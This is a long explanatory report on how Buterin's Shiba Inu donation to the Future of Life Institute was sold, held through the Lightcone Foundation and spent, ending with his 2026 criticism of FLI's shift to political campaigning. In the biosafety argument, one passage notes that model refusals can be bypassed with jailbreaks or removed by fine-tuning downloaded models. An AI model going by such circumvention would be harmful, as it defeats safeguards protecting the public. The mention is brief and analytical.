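Even Buterin's own modest sales probably lowered the price of SHIB. The 660 billion SHIB he sold would have been worth about $14 million at the price used to value the India gift, but all his token sales together raised less than $10 million. Some of the gap may come from prices being taken at different times of day.

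### How the charities raised so much more

Selling in small batches doesn't help if nobody else is trading. Each batch starts at the lower price the previous one left, so ten small sales into a Uniswap pool raise the same amount as one sale of their combined size.

Selling gradually raises more money only if new buyers arrive between sales. Suppose FLI sells tokens quoted at $1 million into the $10 million pool and gets $909,000. If new buyers then pay $909,000 for the same tokens, the price returns to where it was, and FLI can sell another batch on the same terms. After 665 batches, FLI would have about $605 million, all of it paid by the new buyers, though the pool never held much more than $10 million. The charities' money likewise came from people who wanted to own Shiba Inu, many of whom presumably hoped to resell it for more.

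SHIB had many willing buyers in 2021. The listings on OKEx and Binance had opened the coin to customers who would never have used Uniswap, and a seller could spread its orders over several exchanges. Kris Marszalek, the head of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the market was too thin to absorb 50 trillion tokens at once and that CryptoRelief should sell slowly to avoid a panic. But the bubble might burst before a slow sale was finished. Cryptocurrency prices crashed within days of Buterin's gifts, though demand for SHIB did not disappear.

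CryptoRelief was a volunteer effort that had delivered about $1.4 million of medical supplies before the gift. Its organiser, Sandeep Nailwal, publicly promised SHIB holders that the fund would act responsibly, and the fund said professionals were working on the sale. Gfinity Esports' *Here's How Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Charity Donation Has Been Spent So Far* reports that CryptoRelief sold the tokens gradually until September 2021. MEXC's *Shiba Inu sees $464M unwind after Buterin gift*, a reposted article that is unreliable on other points, says the trading firm Wintermute handled the sales. DL News found that they raised $464 million, about 42% of the tokens' paper value on the day of the gift.

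The fund had trouble spending so much money. In January 2022 it agreed to send $100 million back to Buterin, who planned to use it for riskier Covid projects around the world (CoinDesk, *Buterin to Use Returned $100M From SHIB Donation for COVID Projects Worldwide*, 2022). Nearly two years after the gift, DL News found that the fund still held $274 million in crypto wallets, mostly in a digital coin tied to the dollar, and about $40 million in a bank account in Puerto Rico. It could therefore have spent only about $50 million of the proceeds by then.

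Much less is public about FLI's sales. Neither its tax return nor Buterin's accounts show who sold the tokens or when. MEXC denies that FLI sold any, which is hard to believe, since FLI reported a nine-figure loss on asset sales that year and had no other assets on that scale. The selling probably started early, since by the June podcast Buterin had spoken to some of the charities and was impressed by how much they had raised. He thought he could have done better himself if he had talked to traders first.

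FLI also seems to have sold most of its tokens by the end of 2021. According to its balance sheet, reproduced by Intellispect, a site that compiles charities' tax returns, on 31 December it held $78.0 million in cash and savings, $335.0 million in securities that are not publicly traded, and $123.9 million in "other assets". Charities often put cryptocurrency in that last category, so FLI may still have held some of the tokens.

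### What the 2021 tax return shows

FLI had received about $482,000 in donations in 2020 and began 2021 with $2.4 million. Its return for 2021 reports:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions from all donors | $670.5 million |
| Investment income | $2.6 million |
| Loss on asset sales | −$123.6 million |
| Total revenue | $549.5 million |

The contributions include $665,882,523 in gifts other than cash, and the remaining $4.6 million was cash. The widely quoted figure of $665.8 million comes from the non-cash amount. FLI's spokesperson, Ben Cumming, seems to have dropped the last digits instead of rounding up to $665.9 million when he gave Bordelon the value of Buterin's gift. The European filing puts the gift at €603 million, which is probably the same valuation converted at about $1.10 to the euro, close to the rate in 2023, when FLI submitted that filing.

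A charity records donated property at its market value on the day it arrives. If it later sells the property for less, it has to report the difference as a loss, even though it paid nothing for the property. FLI's $123.6 million loss is therefore the amount by which its sale proceeds fell short of the value it had recorded. Part of the shortfall would have come from FLI's own sales pushing the price down and part from the general fall in the market, but the return doesn't list the two separately.

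Subtracting that loss from the $665.9 million leaves $542.3 million, which is the most that FLI is likely to have raised. This figure counts any tokens still unsold at the end of the year at their recorded value. FLI lost another $90.0 million on asset sales in 2022, when it moved most of the money to other organisations. If all of that loss came from leftover tokens, the gift produced only $452.3 million. But some or all of the loss may have come from other investments bought with the proceeds. Buterin's estimate of about $500 million falls near the middle of this range, so it is broadly consistent with the tax returns. The $665.8 million is what the tokens were worth on paper when FLI received them.

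FLI kept between 68% and 81% of the paper value of its tokens, a far larger share than CryptoRelief kept, but most of the difference comes from the starting price.

| Price of a million SHIB | Amount |
|---|---|
| Record high, 10 May 2021 | $35 |
| Paper value of the gift to CryptoRelief | $22 |
| Value of the tokens Buterin burned | $16 |
| Recorded value of the gift to FLI | About $15 |
| Cash FLI received | About $10 to $12 |
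| Cash CryptoRelief received | $9 |

FLI's tokens arrived after the price had fallen, so they had less paper value to lose. If FLI received about 45 trillion tokens, it got an estimated 10% to 30% more cash per token than CryptoRelief.

The return also supports FLI's statement that the gift was unconditional. A charity must report separately any assets that donors have restricted to a particular purpose or period, and FLI reported none at the end of 2021. Buterin had given up control of the money and had also misjudged how it would be divided. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on effective altruism, that he had spread his Shiba gifts widely and that the largest share went to global public health. That was true of the tokens' nominal value, since CryptoRelief's were worth far more than FLI's, but CryptoRelief and GiveWell together received about $517 million in cash, and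 FLI may have received just as much.

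## Where FLI's endowment is held and how it is drawn on

FLI had net assets of $4.3 million at the end of 2025, enough for about five weeks at that year's spending of $46.2 million. It had moved most of its money to other organisations in 2022. One of them, the Lightcone Foundation, now pays nearly all of FLI's bills. Lightcone's first board consisted of four of FLI's five directors.

### Where $537 million went in 2022

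FLI began 2022 with $537.1 million, nearly all of it from the Shiba Inu gift, and ended the year with $11.6 million. The totals in the table come from FLI's *Statements of Financial Position*, filed with the German parliament's lobby register. The recipients' names come from Kindora, a database of grant-makers that copies grant lists from charities' tax returns.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of 2022 | $537.1 million |
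| Donations, dividends and interest | +$4.4 million |
| Losses on investments | −$150.8 million |
| Grant to the Lightcone Foundation | −$162.6 million |
| Grant to the Future of Life Foundation | −$25.0 million |
| Other grants with a named recipient | −$4.2 million |
| Grants with no named recipient | −$180.9 million |
| FLI's own programmes and management | −$6.3 million |
| Net assets at the end of 2022 | $11.6 million |

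FLI lost $150.8 million in 2022, or 28% of the money. It lost $90.0 million on assets it sold, and assets it had not sold fell in value by $60.8 million. It had only $11.4 million of investments left in December, so most of that fall was probably in assets it gave away during the year. Shares, bonds and cryptocurrency all fell in value in 2022. FLI may have begun the year with up to $123.9 million in unsold tokens, but even if those had become worthless, about $27 million of the loss would have come from ordinary investments. Its digital assets were worth $28,400 at the end of the year.

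The $180.9 million is harder to explain. It is almost half of what FLI gave away that year, and only five recipients appear in databases that copy the grant list from FLI's tax return. Besides the two new foundations, these are the Improve the News Foundation ($2.95 million), a conservation group ($1.1 million) and a fellowship programme for AI researchers ($162,000).

The rest may have gone abroad. A US charity must name the American organisations to which it gives more than $5,000, but the public return identifies foreign recipients only by region. In FLI's 2024 return, republished by Siviq, a site that compiles charity filings, the 12 American grants listed add up to the total for American organisations. The return also lists $665,111 to unnamed recipients in sub-Saharan Africa and $331,550 to unnamed recipients in Europe.

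If the 2022 list is equally complete, the missing money did not go to an American charity, including a donor-advised fund at one. FLI has related bodies overseas, including Future of Life Europe, but nothing in its accounts links them to this money. The databases may also have missed a large grant. Without knowing who received the $180.9 million, outsiders can't tell whether FLI can still draw on it.

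### The Lightcone Foundation and the Future of Life Foundation

The Lightcone Foundation is a Nevada charity that makes grants and had no employees in its first year. According to its 2022 return, also on Siviq, it received $112.6 million of FLI's grant in publicly traded securities, which leaves $50.0 million that was presumably cash. It put $10 million into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and its investments lost $5.6 million in value. At the end of the year it had $147.7 million:

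| Asset | Value |
|---|---|
| Publicly traded securities | $129.5 million |
| Stakes in private companies | $11.6 million |
| Hedge funds | $6.5 million |
| Cash and other assets | Under $0.1 million |

Lightcone's board had four members: Tegmark as president, Aguirre as secretary, Chita-Tegmark as treasurer, and Tallinn. Krakovna is the only FLI director who was not on it. Buterin had no seat either. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark, who are married, had half the votes, and Tallinn had a quarter, compared with a fifth at FLI.

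Lightcone, often thought of as FLI's endowment, is legally a supporting organisation of the Future of Life Foundation. The foundation, a charity registered in Washington, DC, helps develop new institutions that reduce large-scale risks. The foundation received $25.0 million from FLI in 2022 and spent nothing that year, according to its return on Siviq. The same four people sat on its board. Lightcone is a "Type II" supporting organisation, meaning the same people control it and the charity it supports. When Lightcone gives money to FLI, it describes the grant as work in support of the foundation's mission.

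FLI has become a supporting organisation too. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 cite the section of tax law that covers such bodies, and a recent filing gives FLI's purpose as supporting the Future of Life Foundation, a much smaller charity that FLI created.

Buterin gave his tokens without conditions, but Lightcone reports all of its assets as donor-restricted on its tax return. FLI must have added the restriction when it transferred the money. The restriction probably only requires Lightcone to spend the money on the Future of Life Foundation's mission, which is almost the same as FLI's.

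### How the money comes back

Lightcone pays FLI through ordinary grants. Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 show that in those years Lightcone gave investments, which FLI recorded as donations and could sell when it needed cash. In 2025 Lightcone seems to have paid in cash.

| Year | From Lightcone | From all other donors | FLI's expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
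| 2023 | $4.25 million | $0.62 million | $16.3 million |
| 2024 | $21.05 million | $0.09 million | $17.4 million |
| 2025 | $45.20 million | $0.04 million | $46.2 million |

FLI also gave Lightcone another $6.5 million in 2023, so Lightcone received about $2.3 million more from FLI than it gave that year. FLI covered its expenses mainly from the money it had kept. By December 2023 it had $1.2 million left, and it has depended on Lightcone's grants since then.

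The 2025 accounts report that a single donor supplied 99% of FLI's income. That donor was Lightcone, and all other donors together gave about $37,000. FLI directors control Lightcone, and FLI had once held the money Lightcone gave, so FLI was not depending on an outsider who could stop giving.

The Future of Life Institute's website describes the same payment as a draw on its endowment to cover a gap between income and spending. The audited accounts show hardly any gap because they count Lightcone's grant as income. The website better reflects what happened, but it does not mention Lightcone or the amount left.

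Lightcone's later balances are less certain. Kindora appears to put Lightcone's total assets at $174.4 million and its latest yearly expenses at $34.1 million. Kindora dates the grants behind these figures to 2026, but those grants include the $4.25 million and $21.05 million that FLI recorded in 2023 and 2024, so the balance is probably from the end of 2024.

If so, Lightcone grew by almost $27 million in two years while giving away $46.0 million. FLI's extra $6.5 million covers only a small part of these two amounts combined. The remaining $66 million or so must have come from investment gains or donors not on these lists. Gains alone could explain it, because US share prices rose by about half over those two years.

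FLI received $25.3 million of the $46.0 million. Another $10.75 million went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $8.0 million to the Improve the News Foundation and $1.9 million to the Beneficial AI Foundation, with which FLI shares some costs. Lightcone therefore holds money for FLI but also funds other groups, and what it gives them is no longer available to FLI.

### What FLI spends

FLI's total expenses are a poor measure of its activity because they include money it moved to related organizations or set aside in a donor-advised fund. The table lists these transfers separately, using the tax returns on ProPublica for the earlier years.

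| Year | Total expenses | Moved to related bodies or set aside | No named recipient | Remaining spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $16.1 million | $10.0 million | – | $6.1 million |
| 2022 | $379.0 million | $187.6 million | $180.9 million | $10.6 million |
| 2023 | $16.3 million | $6.5 million | – | $9.8 million |
| 2024 | $17.4 million | – | – | $17.4 million |
| 2025 | $46.2 million | Not known | Not known | Up to $46.2 million |

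The last column rises every year except 2023, when it dipped slightly, a trend that is not visible in the totals. The largest increase came in 2025, when grants to other charities rose from $7.3 million to $26.7 million. Marketing and communications tripled to $5.8 million, and payroll rose from $3.6 million to $5.0 million. The 2025 accounts do not list the grant recipients, so some of that money could also have gone to related bodies.

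The column leaves out grants from the donor-advised fund, so it understates what Buterin's gift paid for. FLI put $10 million into the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2021, and Lightcone added $20.75 million over the next three years. If all of that money went into the fund, it had $30.75 million for grants that would not appear in FLI's expenses.

### How long the money would last

At the 2025 rate of $46.2 million a year, the money that outsiders can trace would last two to four years from the end of 2025. The simplest estimate takes Lightcone's $174.4 million, subtracts the $45.2 million it gave FLI in 2025 and adds FLI's own $4.3 million. The resulting $133.5 million would last 2.9 years, until late 2028.

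This assumes that Kindora's figure is from the end of 2024, that Lightcone gives money only to FLI, that its investments earn nothing and that no large new donor appears. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Available at the end of 2025 | Spending per year | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest estimate | $133.5 million | $46.2 million | 2.9 years |
| Lightcone also gives $13 million a year to others, as in 2024 | $120.5 million | $59.2 million | 2.0 years |
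| Investments earn 7% a year from the start of 2025 | $145.7 million | $46.2 million | 3.7 years |
| The Future of Life Foundation still has its $25.0 million and gives it all to FLI | $158.5 million | $46.2 million | 3.4 years |
| FLI can still draw on all of the unexplained $180.9 million | $314.4 million | $46.2 million | 6.8 years |

The unexplained grants matter more than any reasonable guess about investment returns. The rate of spending matters too. At the 2024 rate of $17.4 million a year, the $133.5 million would last more than seven years, and FLI can cut grants much faster than it can cut staff.

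An endowment usually pays for an organisation indefinitely out of investment returns, and none of these cases fits that description. Universities typically spend 4% to 5% of their endowments each year. At 5%, Lightcone's $174.4 million would provide $8.7 million a year, less than a fifth of the $46.2 million FLI spent in 2025. Covering all of that spending would take about $924 million, more than Buterin's tokens were worth on the day they arrived. Lightcone gave FLI about 26% of its assets in 2025. FLI is spending the money down, which makes sense if it believes the next few years will decide how AI turns out.

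### Why hold the money separately

FLI's finances page does not explain the arrangement, but US tax law may be one reason for it. A charity that relies on donations usually has to show that at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public. Gifts from any one private donor count towards that third only up to 2% of total support. A charity that fails the test and does not qualify in some other way becomes a private foundation.

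The Future of Life Foundation's 2022 return shows how hard the test is for a charity with one big donor. Almost all of its $25,035,877 in total support came from FLI, and only 2% of the total, $500,718, counted as public. The foundation did not have to pass, because charities are exempt for their first five years. FLI was in a similar position after 2021, since nearly all of its support had come from Buterin, but it was too old for the exemption.

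Becoming a private foundation would have caused serious problems for FLI. Private foundations must pay out about 5% of their investments each year, pay a tax on investment income and follow strict rules on dealings with insiders. They also face a heavy tax on lobbying spending, while public charities can lobby within limits. FLI lobbies in Washington and Brussels, and in 2024 it paid the law firm Dentons $439,130 for strategic and lobbying advice.

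A supporting organisation avoids the test because it takes its status from the charity it supports. This would explain why FLI and Lightcone are attached to the Future of Life Foundation, which was young enough to be exempt. The exemption covers 2022 to 2026. After that, the Future of Life Foundation will have to qualify on its own, and the status of FLI and Lightcone depends on it.

Charities also keep savings in a separate body for more ordinary reasons. If someone sues a campaigning group and wins, money in another corporation is harder to reach. The board of a separate endowment can concentrate on investing and can refuse when programme staff want to spend more, though this check is weaker at FLI because mostly the same people direct both bodies. A separate endowment can also support several charities without passing all the money through one of them.

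### What outsiders can and can't see

Each organisation's tax return is public and lists its directors, assets, senior pay and American grants. A reader can trace much of the money from FLI to Lightcone and back by comparing several returns. But FLI does not publish combined accounts for the group, so no single document gives its total wealth. The returns also come out late, so Lightcone's balance at the end of 2025 is still an estimate.

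Grants from the donor-advised fund are harder to trace. Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists grants that it "recommended" that year, including $1.9 million to FAR AI and $1.4 million to the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team. Sixteen of these grants add up to $8.6 million. Only one of their recipients, The Future Society, is also named in FLI's 2023 return, which lists a grant of $35,000 rather than the $365,000 in the annual report. FLI's unnamed grants that year came to less than $0.3 million, so another body must have paid for nearly all of the sixteen. The donor-advised fund is the most likely payer, and outsiders could not link these grants to FLI without the annual report.

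FLI was less open about the transfers themselves. FLI's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists spending of $4.4 million and income of about $10,000, and says that the endowment covered the difference. It does not mention the grants to Lightcone or the Future of Life Foundation, which were more than 40 times as large as the spending it reports. Even without grants, FLI's accounts show spending of $6.3 million, along with $21,898 in donations and $4.4 million in dividends and interest. FLI disclosed the transfers in its tax return, but a donor who relied on the annual report would have missed them.

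The returns have weaknesses too. On Form 990, a charity must state whether it holds an endowment, directly or through a related organisation, including money its board has chosen to set aside. FLI answered no for 2024. If it had answered yes, it would have had to provide a table of the endowment's balances, gains and withdrawals over five years, figures that outsiders lack. FLI may have thought that Lightcone's money did not count because Lightcone formally supports a different charity, but that is hard to reconcile with the website's description of an endowment.

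Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation also classified the same four directors differently for 2022. Lightcone counted one as independent, while the Future of Life Foundation counted all four. Lightcone's return shows that FLI paid three of them that year: Tegmark $466,421, Aguirre $391,144 and Chita-Tegmark $91,827. The Future of Life Foundation's return lists no pay from related organisations.

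FLI stopped paying Tegmark directly in 2023, but a related organisation paid him $409,755 that year and $457,840 in 2024. FLI's return lists both sums but does not name the payer. FLI also pays some staff and other costs for its sister organisations and later asks them to repay it. At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308, and FLI owed the foundation $430,343. Such arrangements are common among related charities, but they mean FLI's own accounts don't show the full cost of running the group.

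## What FLI did with the money, and why Buterin objected

FLI's first public plan for Buterin's money was a grants programme worth about a twentieth of what the gift eventually raised. *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) announced $25 million in grants over several years and credited Buterin and "the Shiba Inu community". Buterin remembers expecting the whole gift to raise at most that much. FLI may have chosen the figure while it was still selling the tokens and did not know how much they would raise.

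The Future of Life Institute gave the programme four aims. The first was to reduce the risk of human extinction directly, for example through research on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. The second was to prevent events that would wreck international cooperation. FLI's examples were nuclear war, engineered pandemics, an arms race in autonomous weapons and nationalism stirred up by biased media. The third was to support institutions that help countries cooperate, and the fourth was to develop hopeful visions of the future that countries could share.

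These aims resemble the private roadmap that had persuaded Buterin. By his account, it covered all the major risks along with "pro-peace and pro-epistemics initiatives" (pro-epistemics means helping people work out what is true). FLI's public plan relied on research, education and fellowships. It did not mention lobbying or mass campaigns, but it allowed for "other beneficial activities", which could cover almost anything.

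### The Buterin fellowships

The Vitalik Buterin Fellowships pay early-career researchers to work on what FLI calls AI existential safety. This includes studying how AI could cause a catastrophe that humanity would not recover from, and doing technical work to make one less likely. FLI opened the first competition in autumn 2021, for students starting a PhD in 2022. Buterin approved of this use of the money, and CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Thanks Shiba Inu Community as Grant Program Begins* (2022) reported that he thanked the coin's holders.

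The Future of Life Institute pays a PhD fellow's tuition and fees for five years, and may extend the funding. Fellows at universities in the US, UK and Canada also receive $40,000 a year to live on, and there is a $10,000 fund for travel, computing and other research costs. Over five years, living costs and the research fund come to $210,000 per fellow, so even without tuition the original $25 million would have paid for fewer than 120 people.

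Buterin fellows get far better terms than the winners of FLI's 2015 competition did, and can plan a whole PhD. In 2015, a project's yearly budget was often too small to cover one graduate student, and FLI committed the money only a year at a time.

Applicants need a university place and a supervisor who confirms support for their safety research. Postdoctoral applicants need a written commitment from a mentor, but can work in any country. FLI refunds shortlisted PhD applicants' fees for applying to up to five programmes, which helps people who could not otherwise afford to apply widely. Under the 2025 terms, as reproduced by the grants database Granted AI, existing PhD students are also eligible if they would not otherwise have funding for this kind of work. That rule should direct some fellowships to people whose research will change because of the funding.

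Under the supervisor requirement, a professor who wants a funded student has a reason to describe the group's usual research as safety work, as some applicants seem to have done in 2015. FLI can't easily drop the requirement, because a student without a willing supervisor could hardly finish a PhD, so it can only check the research plans carefully.

The fellowships continued as FLI moved into campaigning. FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* gives 5 January 2026 as the latest deadline and says past fellows have done important research and gained posts at leading institutions. FLI has not published a comparison of fellows with applicants it turned down, who may have done just as well.

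### The Nya Dagbladet proposal

In 2022 FLI came close to funding the Nya Dagbladet Foundation, a group it later distanced itself from. The foundation, which is associated with a far-right Swedish online newspaper, had applied for money for a media project. On 13 January 2023 Expo, a Swedish magazine that investigates the far right, reported that FLI had offered the foundation $100,000 in a letter of intent. Expo called the group pro-Nazi and named Musk in the headline.

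Tegmark posted FLI's explanation on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. FLI had received scores of applications that year and was at first positive about the foundation's proposal. It rejected the proposal in November after looking into the foundation's background, and told the foundation before Expo first contacted FLI on 15 December. The foundation received no money, and Musk had no part in FLI's grant decisions.

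If these dates are right, FLI's checks on the foundation worked without pressure from journalists, but FLI should have done them before encouraging it. Tegmark's brother had also published articles in the newspaper, unpaid according to Tegmark, so an early check for personal connections would have given FLI a reason to be careful.

FLI also pointed out in its defence that the Swedish government had certified the foundation as charitable and had given Nya Dagbladet $30,000 in 2021. The government may have missed the problem too, or applied different rules. Its decisions are weak evidence of whether FLI had been careful enough, since FLI's own inquiry had led it to reject the grant.

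Three days after Expo's article, Tegmark said more plainly that FLI regretted not having understood the organisation and its history sooner. He said FLI would improve its processes to make a repeat less likely, but did not say which steps would change. FLI's board now has a conflict-of-interest policy, but FLI has not linked it to this case.

The episode hurt FLI's reputation somewhat but did not reduce its endowment. It also showed a risk of growing so quickly. In 2015, FLI had put applicants through two rounds of review with outside experts. In his statement, Tegmark attributed the final decision in 2022 to FLI's leadership and did not mention outside reviewers.

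### From grants to campaigns

FLI had campaigned before Buterin's gift, most visibly against autonomous weapons. The gift let it campaign on a much larger scale without having to please any donor.

In its best-known campaign, an open letter published in March 2023, FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, but no leading laboratory paused. The letter brought the argument for slowing down to a much larger public, though ChatGPT had made people curious about AI a few months earlier, so it is hard to know how much of the attention FLI caused.

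In October 2025 FLI went further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry, but the leading AI companies continued their work.

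The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since tried to build a broader movement. Its home page lists four recent projects, three of them under communications: the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a campaign called Protect What's Human, and the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day meeting of leaders and advocates in Washington. The fourth, the AI Safety Index, rates AI companies on safety. All four concern AI, although FLI still names biotechnology and nuclear weapons as focus areas. Aguirre, now FLI's chief executive, appeared at the assembly. Tegmark has joined a discussion hosted by Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, and has met Pope Leo XIV.

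Some laws have moved in the direction FLI wants. In mid-2026, FLI reported in its newsletter that Illinois had passed "America's strongest AI safety bill" and that over 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for an option to slow down. Many other groups were pushing for similar measures, and there is no public evidence of how much FLI contributed to either event.

FLI's grants have changed along with its own work. FLI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* describes a programme to bring the public and particular groups into "the movement for safe, secure and beneficial AI". One grant pays for mobilising trade unions in Germany and Greece against the misuse of AI. Another, "Building Parent Power for AI Safety", concerns parents' worries about how children use AI.

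Other grants are closer to the 2021 plan. FLI has supported research by the economist Anton Korinek at the University of Virginia on how very capable AI would affect the economy. It has also funded The Elders, the group of former world leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. FLI's *2025 Grants* lists the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European AI policy, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which promotes research and tries to shape policy.

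FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, of which $26.7 million (58%) went to grants to other charities. FLI reports that it also spent $6.5 million on contractors and professional fees, $5.8 million on media and outreach, $5.0 million on staff and $1.7 million on events and travel. These categories can't show how much went to campaigning, because media and outreach made up only 13% of the total, but staff and contractors also work on campaigns, and the accounts list a grant to mobilise trade unions under grants.

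### Buterin's argument

On 13 March 2026, Buterin explained in a long post on X that his gift did not mean he agreed with what FLI was now doing. He had already raised his concerns with FLI several times, according to Malwa (2026). The title of Malwa's article, *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest*, makes the sums sound larger than they were. About half of the billion dollars went to CryptoRelief, and FLI's spending from 2021 to 2025 was at most about $90 million, excluding transfers to related bodies and the unexplained grants of 2022.

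Buterin's first complaint was that FLI had changed its methods. He had backed a plan that covered many risks, but FLI had since made "cultural and political action" its main approach. The projects on FLI's home page support this description, although FLI continued to fund fellowships and research.

Buterin objects to the change of method partly because he fears that large, coordinated, well-funded political campaigns will have unintended effects. They can provoke a backlash, and they can solve a problem in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody wanted that at the start. He wrote that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy", CryptoPotato reported.

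His main example was biological safety. He described FLI's primary strategy as building refusals into AI models and into the machines that make DNA, so that neither will help someone make a dangerous germ. Users can get around a model's refusals with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks. If they can download the model, they can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples until it stops refusing.

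Buterin predicted that people who depend on safeguards would want to ban open models, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they can download. He expected them to then want to help one trusted company dominate the world and keep everyone else from catching up.

The first part of this argument is strong for open models, whose developers lose control of the safeguards once people have a copy. It is weaker for DNA screening, because a customer can't fine-tune a supplier's screening system and has to deceive it or find another supplier. Screening therefore works better as more suppliers adopt it, which is a reason to require it by law. Tallinn's 2025 grant round backed one such screening service, SecureDNA.

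The prediction is less convincing as a criticism of FLI. People who want safeguards may well come to want limits on open models. But FLI asks every company to stop before building superintelligence and takes no money from any of them. Helping one company win the race would defeat its best-known campaigns. Buterin could reply that campaigners don't control what governments do with their ideas. A government that accepts FLI's warnings might decide that licensing a single national champion is safest.

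Buterin also argued that when governments restrict a dangerous technology, they usually exempt their own security agencies, which may be a source of the danger. He gave leaks from government laboratories as an example. In its 2021 announcement, FLI noted that several countries had biological weapons programmes around 1970 and that international law now forbids them. This could serve as a reply to Buterin, since it shows that governments can agree to restrain themselves. But the history also supports him, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning these weapons and secretly expanded its programme.

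### FLI's reasons for the change

FLI did not immediately respond when CoinDesk asked about Buterin's post, but Buterin had included FLI's reasons in it. FLI had told him that the situation was different from 2021, that artificial general intelligence was approaching quickly, and that somebody had to counter AI companies' large lobbying budgets.

Buterin has since conceded much of the first point. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) noted that AI had gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, in 2026. A PhD takes about five years, so a student who starts now will finish too late if dangerous systems arrive within three, as some of the people he discusses believe they could. FLI's shift makes sense on that timetable, even if fellowships were the better use of money in 2021.

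The second point is harder to settle. In the same essay, Buterin borrows a distinction from Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, between logical debate, an "asymmetric weapon" that works better for people who are right, and rhetoric and force, which work equally well for anyone. Campaign money seems to belong with rhetoric. If FLI and the AI companies try to outspend each other, the companies would probably win because they have far more money. But they will lobby whether or not FLI does, and getting a good argument to voters and legislators still costs money.

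Buterin approved of some of FLI's public work. He was "heartened" by the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which he praised for bringing together conservatives, progressives and libertarians, and people from America, Europe and China. He also welcomed FLI's research on how to stop AI from concentrating power. He seems to accept political work that people with very different views can support, but to fear work that one side could use against another.

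### What Buterin would do instead

Buterin prefers to fund technology that helps people defend themselves. He calls this approach d/acc, where "d" stands for "defensive", "decentralised" and "democratic", among other things, and "acc" for "acceleration". He wants to make attacks harder everywhere, so that safety does not depend on one company or government behaving well.

Buterin had recently committed about $40 million to research on secure hardware and systems that could improve privacy and cybersecurity, nearly as much as FLI spent in total in 2025. Like the chip safeguards that Tallinn and FLI funded in 2024, this work needs hardware that is difficult to tamper with. But Buterin wants the hardware to protect its owner from intruders, while the chip safeguards would let outsiders check or limit what the owner does.

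Secure computers would help against criminals who use AI to break into systems, even if fears of superintelligence proved exaggerated. They might do much less against an AI system that could persuade people to let it in, or that its developers had given wide access. Replacing the world's insecure hardware would also take many years. Defensive technology therefore looks better than FLI's campaigns only if AI progresses gradually.

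Buterin developed his worry about concentrated power in the November essay, which is mainly an answer to Alexander. Alexander had argued against asking worried employees to leave AI companies and speak out, preferring to keep open what he called "Plan C". As Buterin summarizes the plan, the more safety-minded companies race ahead of the others and pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous. They use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up.

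Buterin thought this worked the same way as a cruder plan for America to win the race. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) lists the assumptions he questioned, including that anyone can make such a system safe and that the leader can stay in control under pressure. If several companies followed the plan, each would see the others as a threat, and they would race one another. Plans to share the wealth would also leave most of the world without an enforceable claim to it, because they focus on the companies' own countries.

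*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply. Alexander's first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree to pause. His second is a pause among the companies most concerned with safety, though he accepted that they might fail to agree. His first choice is close to what FLI campaigns for, so Buterin's essay does not simply continue Buterin's quarrel with FLI. Buterin and FLI largely agree about the danger of letting a few companies race.

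Buterin's own proposals would also need political campaigning. One is a "transparent sandbox" that would divide a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, between several jurisdictions so that no single organisation held them all. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also wants oversight across borders. Companies would be unlikely to hand over parts of their most valuable property unless governments made them, and governments would have to trust one another enough to take part.

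### What an unconditional gift gives up

Buterin could criticise FLI in public, but he couldn't make it change course or return the money. Someone who makes an unconditional gift to a charity gives up ownership and control of the money. The directors must use it for the charity's stated purposes, but they need not follow the donor's later wishes or even the plan that persuaded the donor to give. FLI regards this as an advantage and says the gift helps guarantee its independence.

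Conditions on Buterin's gift could have changed the outcome, and the most useful would have been a cap on how much FLI could keep. If he had asked FLI to pass on anything above the $25 million he expected, and it had still raised as much, some $475 million would have gone to other charities. He had little reason to ask because he didn't expect the gift to raise so much.

He could also have restricted the gift to research and fellowships. Charities can often get around such a restriction by spending the gift on work they would have done anyway and moving their other money to whatever they prefer. FLI would have found that difficult, because it has hardly any other money. A ban on political spending would therefore have worked, but it would also have prevented FLI from responding when AI advanced faster than expected. A vaguer condition, such as spending the money to reduce the risk of extinction,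 would have changed nothing, since FLI believes its campaigns reduce that risk.

Restrictions also have to be enforced, which in the US is usually the job of a state's attorney general. Donors often can't sue unless the gift agreement lets them. Paying in instalments, as Musk seems to have done, gives a donor more practical influence, because a recipient still waiting for money has a reason to keep the donor satisfied. But Buterin believed the bubble was about to burst. If he had held back most of the tokens to keep some influence, they might soon have been worthless.

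A donor-advised fund could have avoided that problem, because the charity running it could have sold the tokens immediately while Buterin kept his say over the grants. But he would have needed to find a charity willing to accept an enormous quantity of a joke coin within days, and then choose the grants himself or hire people to do it.

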